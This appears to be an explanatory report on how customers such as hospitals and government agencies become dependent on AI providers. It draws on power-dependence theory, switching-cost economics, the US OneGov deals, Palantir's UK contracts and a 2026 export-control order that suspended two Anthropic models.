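# Dependence on AI providers as a channel of control, and how to design against it

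## What does it mean to be controlled through dependence on an AI provider?

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) that they neither own nor run. Their software sends requests over the internet to a model on another company's computers, and they pay for the answers. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the service through which customers use it. Renting spares customers the expense of building a large model, which very few organisations could afford. It also gives the provider, and the companies whose chips and data centres it relies on, some power over what customers can do.

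A hospital might use three AI tools, each bought from a different vendor. One summarises patient records, another ranks arrivals in the emergency department by urgency, and a third answers staff questions about rotas and drug protocols. All three call the same model. If the provider of that model suspends access, multiplies its price or alters how the model weighs a report of chest pain, all three tools are affected on the same day. The hospital has no contract with the provider and may not know that its tools all depend on it.

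### The layers of supply

The supply chain for such tools has five layers: chips, cloud computing (rented space on other companies' servers), models, connecting software that passes requests between systems, and the applications that staff see. A different company can control each layer. Each company can do three things to the hospital: refuse the service, change it or observe its use.

| Layer | Refuse | Change | Observe |
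|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The designer or manufacturer, by not selling; a government, through export controls | The designer, in new generations and in the software that drives the chips | Ordinarily nobody outside the data centre, once the chips are in place |
| Cloud computing | The cloud company, by closing an account or rationing capacity | The cloud company: prices, location, hardware | The cloud company: volumes and timing, and content where contract and encryption allow |
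| Models | The developer and its licensed partners; for a model anyone can download, only the chosen host | The developer: behaviour, usage rules, retirement of old versions | Whoever runs the model: requests and answers, within the contract |
| Connecting software | The operator | The operator: which model receives a request | The operator: who uses which model, and often for what |
| Applications | The vendor | The vendor: features, and the model behind them | The vendor: the records that pass through |

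Control over one layer of the AI supply chain often extends to the next. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, described in 2025 how developers of large models came to rely on the owners of data centres. In their early, exclusive partnership, Microsoft gave OpenAI computing at a fraction of the usual cost in return for billions of dollars in cloud commitments and a share of OpenAI's future revenue. By 2025 OpenAI no longer relied on Microsoft alone, and the institute saw the relationship moving towards mutual dependence. Even so, a hospital that uses an OpenAI model also depends on whichever companies host it.

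At the model layer, a provider's power to refuse service depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. A closed model runs only on the servers of its developer or of partners the developer has licensed. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it without the developer's servers. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that only OpenAI and Microsoft's cloud offered GPT-5, then a leading closed model, while 16 companies offered the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3. If one of those 16 turned the hospital away, the hospital could still use the model through another.

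A provider's power to change a service attracts less attention than its power to refuse it, but can harm customers as much. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) reports that when OpenAI changed the connection points for GPT-3.5, an earlier model, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations. Intermediaries can also observe how customers use models. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a gateway that passes customers' requests to many different models, and it publishes monthly statistics on which models they choose, for what kinds of work and at what cost. The published figures are anonymous and aggregated, but they give an idea of how much an intermediary can see.

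### Capture and its neighbours

An organisation is dependent when it needs something that another party controls and that it cannot replace in time at a bearable cost. Dependence becomes capture when that party gains control over the organisation's decisions because the organisation cannot do without its supply. Suppose a hospital uses a provider's AI to rank arriving patients, and the provider demands the right to train future models on patient records. The hospital objects but signs, because it has dismissed the nurses who used to do the ranking by hand. The provider has made a decision about patient privacy that belonged to the hospital.

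Control through dependence differs from regulatory capture, in which a public regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. It also differs from ordinary market power, the ability to hold prices above the competitive level. A hospital that overpays for its software still decides how to treat its patients, and a provider with a small market share can have strong leverage over a customer that built everything around its product. A technical outage is different too, because nobody intends it or uses it to demand anything, and it ends when the fault is repaired. But an outage gives a fair measure of dependence, since the functions that stop are the ones through which a provider could later apply pressure.

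"Anti-capture design" is a convenient label for remedies such as using several suppliers, running models in-house, setting rules on moving data, and independent supervision. It is not an established term with an agreed definition.

### Power, exit and domination

The idea that dependence confers power is much older than AI. The sociologist Richard Emerson gave it a compact form. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person or group "powerful" without saying over whom. Power, he argued, is a property of a relation, and it "resides implicitly in the other's dependency". He wrote this as an equation:

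P(A over B) = D(B on A)

The left side is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. The right side is B's dependence on A, which rises the more B is invested in goals that A can help or hinder, and falls the more easily B can achieve those goals without A. Emerson insisted that any measure of dependence include the cost of the alternatives. A rival model that the hospital could adopt only after a year of clinical testing therefore reduces the hospital's dependence much less than one it could adopt immediately.

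Dependence usually runs in both directions, so Emerson defined a power advantage as the difference between A's power over B and B's power over A. The provider depends little on the hospital, because one hospital's fees are a tiny part of the provider's income. A health ministry that buys the same software for every hospital in a country has more power over the provider, because its fees are a larger part of that income.

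Emerson also separated two responses to an unequal relation that are easy to confuse. In what he called cost reduction, the weaker party adjusts its own values until the demand hurts less. The hospital might rewrite its privacy policy so that training on patient records no longer breaches it. The pain goes, but the inequality remains and the next demand will meet the same weakness. A balancing operation alters the dependence itself, and Emerson's scheme allows exactly four:

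1. The weaker party reduces its investment in what the stronger one supplies. The hospital keeps nurses who can rank arrivals without the tool.
2. The weaker party cultivates other sources, such as a second model in working order.
3. The stronger party comes to value the weaker one more. The hospital might become a prized research partner.
4. The stronger party loses its own alternatives, typically because the weaker ones form a coalition. Hospitals that negotiate jointly leave the provider with nobody else to sell to.

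Most proposals for protecting customers of AI providers fall under the second operation. The first and fourth need no new technology at all.

When a supplier or institution starts to treat people badly, they can leave or stay and demand change. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit costs the supplier revenue but conveys little about what went wrong. People who stay can explain the problem, but the supplier can ignore them if nobody is able to leave. Exit can also weaken voice. In a passage quoted by Washington Monthly, Hirschman observed that those who run a "lazy monopoly" "may actually have an interest in creating some limited opportunities for exit", because the loudest critics then go. The magazine gives the example of private schools drawing off the parents who would have pressed hardest for better public ones.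 Something similar could happen among hospitals that use the same AI provider. If a teaching hospital with its own engineers moves to another model, the district hospitals that stay are left without the customer best able to argue with the provider.

Emerson noted that power exists as a potential even when nobody exercises it. The philosopher Philip Pettit treated that potential as itself an injury to freedom. In *Freedom as Antipower*, Pettit (1996) revived a republican tradition, going back to Rome, in which the opposite of a free person is a slave. He takes freedom in this tradition to mean not being defenceless against interference by someone else. A slave with a kind master may go years without interference but is still unfree, because this depends on the master's goodwill. By this reasoning, a provider that could cut off the hospital at will already dominates it, however reliable the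 service has been.

Someone can also interfere with a person's choice without dominating him. Suppose a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and tells her to return it only on a day's notice. If he asks for the key that evening and she refuses, she interferes with his choice but does not dominate him, because she is acting on his terms. Similarly, an AI provider does not dominate a hospital by enforcing a usage rule that the hospital helped to write and can contest. Pettit (2006) argued that this view of domination places limits on property and exchange without casting "a cold eye on commerce".

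Not everyone accepts that unused power matters in itself. *Freedom and Actual Interference* defends the rival view that freedom is the absence of interference, and replies to Pettit that a law can interfere with one action while preventing greater interference overall. A provider's power to cut off abusive customers might easily do the same. Other critics question whether a very remote threat can make anyone less free. Their objection matters for budgets, because a hospital should spend less to guard against an unlikely refusal of service than against a likely one. It is a weaker reason to leave the provider's power out of an assessment of the hospital's dependence. The likelihood of refusal depends on who runs the provider and which government it answers to, and both can change faster than the hospital can replace its systems.

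### A test of accountable control

Control over a dependent organisation is sometimes justified. A provider may have good grounds to suspend an account used for fraud, and a government may have good grounds to order the suspension. Such cases differ from capture if whoever holds the power has to answer for its use. The works of Emerson, Hirschman and Pettit suggest four things to look for when judging this.

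- Reasons: the holder must explain a refusal or a change in enough detail for the customer to dispute it.
- Review: somebody other than the holder can examine the decision and reverse it before the damage is done.
- Consequences: the holder loses money, contracts or legal standing when it acts wrongly.
- A usable exit: the customer can move elsewhere in time and at a bearable cost.

The requirement of exit comes from Emerson's point that dependence is affected by how difficult or expensive the alternatives are. Voice, in Hirschman's sense, needs reasons and review to be more than complaint, and consequences give the provider a motive to listen. Following Pettit, the questions apply to the contract and technical arrangements as they stand today, before anything has gone wrong, so pointing to the provider's clean record does not answer them.

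Being able to switch providers easily can make up for a customer getting little explanation of a provider's decisions. If the hospital could change models overnight, it might not much care why one provider had refused it. But its patients have no contract with the provider and cannot choose the model that ranks them in the queue, and switching gives them no say over either provider. Their protection has to come mainly from reasons, review and consequences. Control is unaccountable when its holder does not have to give reasons, face review or bear consequences before those affected, who include more than the paying customers.

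### How concentrated supply is

Market concentration is well documented in cloud computing. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, put worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 55% in a year. Amazon held 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Together they held 61%, down from the 63% that Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reported a year earlier. Amazon lost three points over the year and Google gained three, so much of the change was among the three leaders.

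Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and SpaceX entered Synergy's top ten for the first time. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) gives shares of 2% for Anthropic and 3% for SpaceX, including its AI business xAI, compared with 4% for Oracle and 2% for CoreWeave, a specialist in AI computing. All these percentages cover cloud infrastructure in general, of which AI-specific services make up only about a third, so they are a rough guide to who could refuse computing to an AI developer. Nvidia is the largest supplier of AI processors, but Google now sells its own to other data-centre operators, and TelecomTV notes that these sales contributed meaningfully to Google's cloud revenue.

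Closed AI models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, according to two widely cited figures. Brookings credits the figures to researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech and explains them by lock-in, where leaving a provider costs so much that a customer accepts terms it would otherwise refuse. The figures come from a paper by Nagle and Yue, which supports a narrower claim.

Nagle and Yue collected daily data from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models through a single connection. Open models processed on average 20.67% of the tokens, the fragments of text that providers count to measure use, and earned 4.18% of the revenue. The researchers estimated revenue by multiplying each model's tokens by its lowest listed price. OpenRouter carried just under 1% of the market. The data leave out subscription chatbots such as ChatGPT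 and cannot include open models that organisations run on their own machines. In the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Nagle gave the rounded figures and named OpenRouter as their source. The Brookings version omits the platform and the dates.

The sample is also unusual for an argument about lock-in. Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models, since its purpose is to let them switch between models. These customers still preferred closed models, which cost about six times as much and scored roughly 10% better on a test of graduate-level science questions. Nagle and Yue list switching costs, trust in a brand and aversion to foreign models as possible explanations, but say they cannot separate them. Their result shows a strong preference for closed models, but not that customers were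 unable to leave.

The usage figure is also already out of date. On OpenRouter itself, open-weight models later reached 69.1% of the tokens that the investor Tunguz could classify as open or closed, though this figure comes from a snapshot on his blog, not a study. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens on Vercel's own gateway rose from 11% in April 2026 to 36% in July. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a peak of 62% on 22 August.

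Spending has shifted much less. In July, open-weight models received 8.6% of spending on Vercel's gateway, while the four largest closed-model developers received 89%, with Anthropic alone receiving 65%. Vercel suggests that customers sort models by the difficulty of the task before comparing prices, so they use cheap models for bulk work and expensive ones for the rest. If so, spending is probably the better guide to where dependence would hurt, because it is concentrated on work that customers do not trust cheaper models to do. Both platforms serve software developers who chose a service built for switching, so their customers are not representative of hospitals or ministries.

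### Why rivalry does not free the customer

There is real competition at the top of the AI market. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude 3 Opus displaced it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that from then until the middle of 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and models held it for a median of about seven weeks. The tally counts models, not companies, so it may include cases where a developer overtook its own earlier model. Still, the frequent changes suggest that no one firm is pulling away from the others.

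Some customers plainly benefit. Among teams that ran more than 10 million tokens through Vercel's gateway in both June and July 2026, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between the two months. Vercel concludes that "nothing locks a customer in", because changing models there takes one line of code. Vercel has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the gateway, but the behaviour of its larger customers supports it. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026) also show that no single model was used by a fifth or more of its teams between mid-August and mid-November.

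Emerson objected to claims about power that don't specify whom it is over, and his objection explains how all this can be true while the hospital remains stuck. Dependence is a relation between one provider and one customer, which market shares and league tables don't measure. It is greater the more that customer would have to spend to replace the supply. Providers compete hardest for work that isn't yet tied to any of them. Once the hospital has tested its triage tool on one model, trained its staff around the results and satisfied its insurers, switching to a better model is expensive. Hirschman saw a further weakness in competition. Rival firms can trade dissatisfied customers, each gaining about as many as it loses, so that none feels much pressure to improve. If every provider reserves the right to suspend accounts without explanation, a customer can't escape that condition by switching.

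Competition between models also does not reduce dependence on the layers beneath them, since two competing developers may rent from the same cloud company. And some customers can switch models more easily than others. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) found that most applications with more than a million requests used 11 or more models, while those with the fewest requests typically used one. The hospital's tools, each built on one model, resemble the applications with the fewest requests. The hospital gains little from a new leading model every seven weeks until somebody has paid to test the triage tool on a second model.

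## How does a customer lose the ability to leave?

To leave its provider, the hospital would have to test the triage tool on a second model and redo the instructions, stored data, staff routines and contract terms that suit the current one. Every month of use adds more of these. Each addition makes the tool work better, so nobody records that it also makes leaving harder.

### What the customer would have to rebuild

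An application sends the model a prompt, a set of written instructions, with every request. The triage tool's prompt might run to several pages because engineers added a sentence each time the model misread a drug name or judged a child by adult thresholds. Those sentences correct one model's faults, but a replacement would have different faults, which the hospital can find only by testing it on cases with known answers. Engineers call this an evaluation.

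A software engineer who writes the newsletter Tech Trenches and runs AI search systems for dozens of clients says that switching chat models takes a changed setting and an evaluation. Skipping the evaluation is dangerous because the software keeps running and shows no error even if the answers get worse. The evaluation may also favour the old model. If the hospital built its test cases from its present model's mistakes, a rival could pass them all and still fail on something nobody thought to test.

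Stored embeddings are harder to move than prompts. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The hospital's protocol assistant embeds every protocol page once and stores the results. When a nurse asks a question, the assistant embeds it and finds the pages with the most similar embeddings. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers per text. Another model may also produce 1,536 numbers, but its 47th number is unrelated to the 47th number from OpenAI's model. If the hospital embeds new questions with one model and searches pages embedded by the other, the search still returns plausible-looking results, but they are the wrong pages.

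The reliable fix is to embed every document again, rebuild the index and test the search before staff use it. In April 2026 OpenAI told customers that it would switch off text-embedding-3-small in October, then withdrew the notice the same day, saying it was a mistake. The Tech Trenches engineer had already started to work out the cost of moving, and estimated weeks of work and tens of thousands of dollars across all clients. Almost all of that money would pay for engineers' time, since embedding ten million pages of 1,000 tokens each costs only $200 at two cents per million tokens. This is one practitioner's estimate of a migration that proved unnecessary, but it suggests that the price of a service is a poor guide to the cost of leaving it.

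Customers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. With a closed model, the adjusted parameters stay on servers that the provider or its partners control. Garland, a government procurement lawyer, argues that nobody has built a way to move a fine-tuned deployment between vendors. He compares the result to car parts that the customer owns but that fit only one chassis. This fairly describes the parameters of closed models, but it is too pessimistic about the work behind them. A hospital that kept its training examples can use them to fine-tune a rival's model, although it has to pay for the training and testing again. If it fine-tuned an open-weight model on its own machines, it already has the parameters.

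AI agents, models that act through other software, tie a customer to a provider in two more ways. Someone has to describe each tool, such as the appointments system, in the format the agent's platform requires. Many agents also keep a memory of earlier work, which shapes how they handle the next task. The hospital might be able to export that memory as text, but a different agent may not act on it the same way.

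Staff also get used to particular tools. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, argued that habit ties federal workers to their AI tools more than technical incompatibility does. She said she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account with her projects in it. Taking a familiar tool away may not end its use. In a Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. The hospital that dismissed its triage nurses has a more serious problem, because it can no longer return to its old way of working while it changes models.

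A contract with a minimum spend or a long notice period makes leaving more expensive. A contract can also make leaving cheaper by requiring the supplier to help with the handover or to give the customer the software written for it.

### How much worse can the service get?

Economists have studied switching costs extensively. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) surveys the literature briefly, and *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveys it at length. The longer survey describes how lock-in gives a vendor market power over a buyer after the first sale, and it treats introductory offers and price wars as competition for that later power.

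A short calculation shows how much power a given switching cost confers. Let S be the one-off cost of moving, and g the value the customer loses each year because the rival's service is worse. Let r be the discount rate, the yearly return the customer could earn on its money elsewhere. At that rate, a cost of x every year for ever is equivalent to paying x/r today. Now suppose the provider makes its terms permanently worse by w a year. Staying costs the customer w/r, and leaving costs S + g/r. The customer stays as long as

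w ≤ rS + g

Suppose switching would cost a customer $2 million, its discount rate is 10%, and a rival's service is worth $300,000 a year less to it than its current provider's. At that discount rate, the switching cost is equivalent to $200,000 a year. The current provider can therefore raise its price or let its quality slip by up to $500,000 a year, and a customer that calculates correctly will stay.

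The result depends on how far ahead the customer looks and how good the rival is. A public body that must recover the $2 million cost of moving within three years will tolerate about $967,000 a year, almost twice the earlier figure. If the rival is better by $200,000 a year, g is negative and cancels the switching cost, so the customer leaves at the first deterioration. Competition between developers therefore helps locked-in customers by improving their alternatives, even though it does not change S.

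Lock-in need not leave the customer worse off overall. *Coordination and Lock-In* argues that competition for new customers can adequately replace ordinary competition. In the example, an initial discount worth $5 million would fully compensate the customer for losing $500,000 a year forever. But the buyer has to foresee that loss and bargain for the discount, and in a public service the official who accepts a cheap offer may have left by the time the contract is up for renewal. A discount also doesn't help patients if the provider later demands their records.

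The formula also assumes that the old service keeps running while the customer moves, which isn't true if the provider withdraws it suddenly. If the customer loses $50,000 for each day without the service and needs 60 days to migrate, the interruption costs $3 million on top of the $2 million for the move itself, even if the rival's service is free. A credible threat of immediate cut-off therefore raises what the customer will tolerate from $500,000 to $800,000 a year, at least until it has prepared a fallback. Sixty days' notice would remove the extra $3 million, so a notice period can be worth more to a customer than a large discount.

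### Entry for a dollar

In August 2025, the US government tried very low introductory prices for AI on a large scale. Through a programme called OneGov, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other federal agencies, offered them ChatGPT or Claude for $1 for a year, and Google's Gemini for 47 cents.

Ask Sage, a small company that sells AI tools to government, protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears disputes over federal contracts. It argued that a $1 unlimited licence was out of line with commercial practice, risked lock-in and would hinder later competition. GAO dismissed the protest in December 2025 without ruling on these arguments. Its decision, *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), explains that the General Services Administration (GSA) had changed the price list in an existing contract with a reseller, Carahsoft, rather than awarding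 a new contract. GAO does not review how agencies administer existing contracts. It makes an exception for changes that go beyond a contract's original scope, but only an actual or prospective bidder can invoke it. Ask Sage sold its products through Carahsoft, so it was a supplier, not a bidder. GAO dismissed a parallel protest over Claude on the same day.

By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, and 3.4 million government users had access. Garland observes that this is somewhat more than the estimated federal workforce, so it is a poor measure of how many people use the tools. Anthropic's own figures, in MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*, measure use more directly. They show that use of Claude across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year.

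Garland's main complaint is that the cheap offers generally covered the chat window but not the application programming interface (API), the connection through which an agency's own software sends requests to a model. API access lets an agency build tools that work with several providers. In agencies that lacked it, staff formed habits around particular products while engineers had little chance to make those products interchangeable.

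The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave its staff Claude in December 2025. As the $1 offer neared its end in October 2026, the department announced that it would award Anthropic an interim contract without competition. According to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, the department justified this in its notice by citing "continuity of the existing Claude deployment". Tillipman read the notice as an admission of dependence and pointed out that the functions it listed were fairly general chatbot services.

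Yet HHS had recently managed without Claude. Earlier in 2026, after the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out, President Trump banned Anthropic's tools across the government, and HHS disabled them. A federal judge later blocked the ban. In FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*, the contract lawyer David Timm said that the department had been able to "muddle through", presumably with other models. HHS's Food and Drug Administration began moving its chatbot Elsa from Claude to Gemini. HHS could evidently leave Claude, but it preferred not to go through the trouble of switching again. The six-month contract is worth less than $350,000 if HHS used the right legal authority. At that price, even a modest switching cost is enough to keep a customer from leaving.

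Tillipman warned that agencies' bargaining power would "not survive renewal". So far, the renewals have been milder than that warning suggested. Under an agreement due to start in October 2026, OpenAI will give agencies half off its usual price per token for 27 months, with no minimum order, according to GSA. Anthropic followed with a 40% discount, and its agreement includes the API. Google has extended its 47-cent offer twice, most recently to the end of February 2027, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

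Agencies now pay more than a dollar, though three companies competing for the same users still have reason to offer good terms. But a percentage discount protects an agency only while the list price stays the same, and a GSA official quoted in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026) expects prices to "eventually increase".

### Palantir in British public services

Palantir, a US company that sells software for combining and analysing large stores of data, has a longer history of offering British public bodies low introductory prices. Its platform belongs to the application layer and is not a language model, but customers organise their data and working routines around it in much the same way.

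In March 2022 the UK government launched Homes for Ukraine, which placed refugees with British hosts, and Palantir offered to run the scheme's data system for free. Tech Trenches reports that the system was live in nine days. When the free period ended after six months, the government awarded Palantir a £4.5 million contract without a tender, and then another for £5.5 million. daily.dev's *UK saves 'millions' of pounds by ditching Palantir for refugee system* gives the same sums and adds that the government's chief commercial officer had raised concerns about Palantir's use of free pilots to gain a foothold.

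The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, found that the department responsible had planned to leave earlier, when a contract expired in 2023, after calculating that changing supplier could be better value. UKAuthority's *DLUHC retains Palantir as IT supplier for Homes for Ukraine programme* reports that the department looked into the change and then kept Palantir.

The department began to build its own replacement in the summer of 2024. MHCLG Digital's *From emergency to sustainability* (2026), written by the team that did the work, gives an unusually detailed account of the exit. The team had less than a year to build the system and transfer three years of records. It limited the first version to essential features, moved the data in phases to check each one, and held drop-in sessions for council staff. It also had three years of research on what users needed, which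 belonged to the department, not the supplier. The new system went live in September 2025, and the department ended the old contract. The department claims that the change saves millions of pounds a year in running costs, but this figure leaves out the cost of building the replacement.

Palantir's reply, in Tech Trenches' paraphrase, is that the exit proves there was no lock-in. It proves that the lock-in was not permanent. But when a department thinks another supplier could be better value, investigates switching and renews anyway, switching costs have probably affected its decision. A better defence is that refugees needed homes at once, and an ordinary tender could hardly have produced a working system in nine days. But the department could have accepted the free offer and started planning its exit in the same week.

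The National Health Service (NHS) used Palantir's Foundry software for £1 during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2023 it awarded a group led by Palantir a contract for the Federated Data Platform, which links data across hospitals. Tech Monitor's *Palantir awarded huge contract to run NHS’s Federated Data Platform* put the value at £480 million, while later reports give £330 million over seven years. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, objected that the NHS would have nothing to show for the money when the subscription ended. In TechRadar's *Government considers break clause in Palantir’s £330 million NHS data contract*, he said the contract leaves all specially written software and intellectual property with the supplier.

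The contract had a break clause that let the government leave in early 2027. Two parliamentary committees urged ministers to use it. In July 2026 the Health and Social Care Committee asked them to start assessing alternatives so that a replacement could be ready by March 2027, according to a Register article reposted by SoylentNews (2026). By September the health minister had warned that normal procurement made this unlikely.

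In November the minister, James Frith, told Parliament that Palantir would stay until March 2029. The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029* reports that a new tender will start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. To finish a tender of that length by March 2027, the government would have had to start in about September 2025, ten months before the committee's letter. The government still had the right to leave when MPs pressed ministers to use it, but it no longer had time for an ordinary tender.

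Foxglove, a group that campaigns against the contract, disputes that the government had run out of time. europeanpowell's *One end date is not an exit* relays Foxglove's argument that Palantir must provide up to 24 months of bridging support if the government ends the contract. If that is right, ministers could have used the break clause in March 2027 and kept Palantir's help until March 2029, when the contract will now end. Whether this was a practical option depends largely on what the support would cover and cost. Ministers also had a serious reason for caution, since a failed handover could disrupt patients' care.

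Hospitals depend on Palantir's platform to different degrees. Of the 139 NHS trusts that NHS England counted as live in June 2026, 52 used none of its applications, according to an official cited in The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract*. Ministers still concluded that removing Palantir would be "too disruptive". It could be, if some of the other 87 trusts rely on the platform to schedule operations or discharge patients. In that case, a single national contract keeps the whole service with the supplier because the most dependent trusts would find it hard to leave.

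UA.News' *Britain extends Palantir’s NHS contract until 2029* reports that Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the final destination" and wants the next contract to require interoperability. Britain's grid operator may depend on Palantir even more. europeanpowell cites a report that the operator awarded Palantir a contract directly because the operator's critical processes relied too heavily on the company to hold a competition. The report is third-hand, but if it is accurate, the operator's dependence on Palantir became the legal reason for prolonging that dependence.

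### Do coding tools make leaving cheap?

AI may itself be making it cheaper to switch providers. Gateways such as Vercel's already handle the change of model. Coding assistants can rewrite the connections between systems, translate an agent's tools into another platform's format and write the script that re-embeds a document store. On this view, customers were locked in because software was expensive to write, which is no longer true.

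Suppose coding tools halve the switching cost in the earlier example, from $2 million to $1 million. The worsening that the customer will tolerate falls by only a fifth, from $500,000 to $400,000 a year, because the rival's service is still $300,000 a year worse. The tools could help more in a sudden withdrawal, where cutting the migration from 60 days to 30 would save $1.5 million. Whether they can cut it that much depends on how much of the 60 days goes into writing code. Coding tools can't shorten an 18-month public tender, and they can help only a little when clinicians have to review a new model's decisions on enough real cases to trust it.

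Records of customers' behavior give mixed evidence on how easily they can switch. Most of the larger teams on Vercel's gateway can move work between models quickly. But an application that calls many models may give each a separate job, and its owner may have no tested substitute for the one that does the hardest work. HHS coped without Claude when staff needed a general chatbot, but the Homes for Ukraine team needed about a year to replace a system that held many sensitive records and that councils used every day.

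The Tech Trenches engineer, who favours designing every system for replacement, estimates that leaving a provider takes days or weeks if the customer has prepared and months or years if not. To prepare, the customer keeps the original documents, maintains the code that re-embeds them and rehearses the move every quarter with representative data. This estimate is one practitioner's judgement, but it fits the cases above. Coding tools make this preparation easier, but someone still has to do it in advance.

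Customers usually rent their coding tools too, and providers change the terms. The same engineer notes that OpenAI halved the usage of Codex, its coding assistant, included in its $200 plan from 30 October 2026, while Anthropic raised its limits during the year. A hospital that plans to use its provider's coding assistant to move to a rival should check that the assistant would still work if the provider closed the hospital's account.

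## What has happened when access was withdrawn?

A locked-in customer is worst off when the service stops before the customer has started switching to another provider. Anthropic's customers faced this on 12 June 2026, when the company obeyed a US government order and switched off its two newest models for everybody, three days after releasing them.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against that use and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

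At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to stop any foreign national from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The department invoked export controls, the laws that restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and a law firm's note in the National Law Review described it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

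An order about nationality is much harder to carry out than one about location. A provider can usually guess a user's country from their internet address, but not their citizenship. A single access key may also serve thousands of people in a customer's organisation, none of whom the provider can identify. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown.

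An American hospital with only American staff therefore lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. Anthropic could have kept such customers connected if it had already collected proof of every user's citizenship. But then it would hold identity documents for everyone who used its models and know more about them.

The government's reason was security. Someone had reported a way to bypass one of Fable 5's safeguards, and officials feared that hostile actors could use it. This could justify acting without notice, since warning customers a week ahead would also have warned attackers. Anthropic had also helped make the government's case by arguing that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that the company had written the legal justification for the order.

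Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply with the directive but disagreed with it. It called the reported weakness narrow and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of capability without anyone needing to bypass a safeguard. It argued that no developer can yet make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence.

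Anthropic later reported that, in its tests, several weaker models matched what Fable 5 had done in the case that worried the government. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If both claims are true, the suspension probably added little security. But both come from Anthropic, which lost business while the order was in force, and officials did not have two weeks of test results when they acted.

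Some observers suspected another motive, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who now criticizes the administration's policy on Anthropic, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on the company or "extreme national-security hawkery" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A fuller explanation from the government would have helped outsiders judge and given Anthropic something definite to contest.

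### What customers lost and what they got back

Anthropic's less powerful models stayed available, including the latest of them, Claude Opus 4.8, so most customers could return to the model they had used the previous week. They also had only three days to build anything around Fable 5, which made the episode a mild test of dependence. If Anthropic had withdrawn a model after two years of use, customers would have had far more prompts, test results and staff habits to replace.

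Customers whose software adopted the newest model automatically were more exposed. If the vendor of the hospital's triage tool had set it to call the latest Anthropic model, on Friday evening the tool would have either stopped or sent its requests to a fallback model that nobody had tested on patients. The National Law Review note advised companies to check model names, routing rules and fallback settings for hidden uses of Fable 5, and to review any substitute before relying on it.

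Intermediaries had a legal problem as well as a technical one. If a company's sales platform or coding tool passed a foreign employee's request to a controlled model, the company might have to prevent that access. The note therefore advised customers to ask whether their vendors might still be routing requests to a suspended model. It warns of possible problems but does not report how many systems failed or how much money customers lost.

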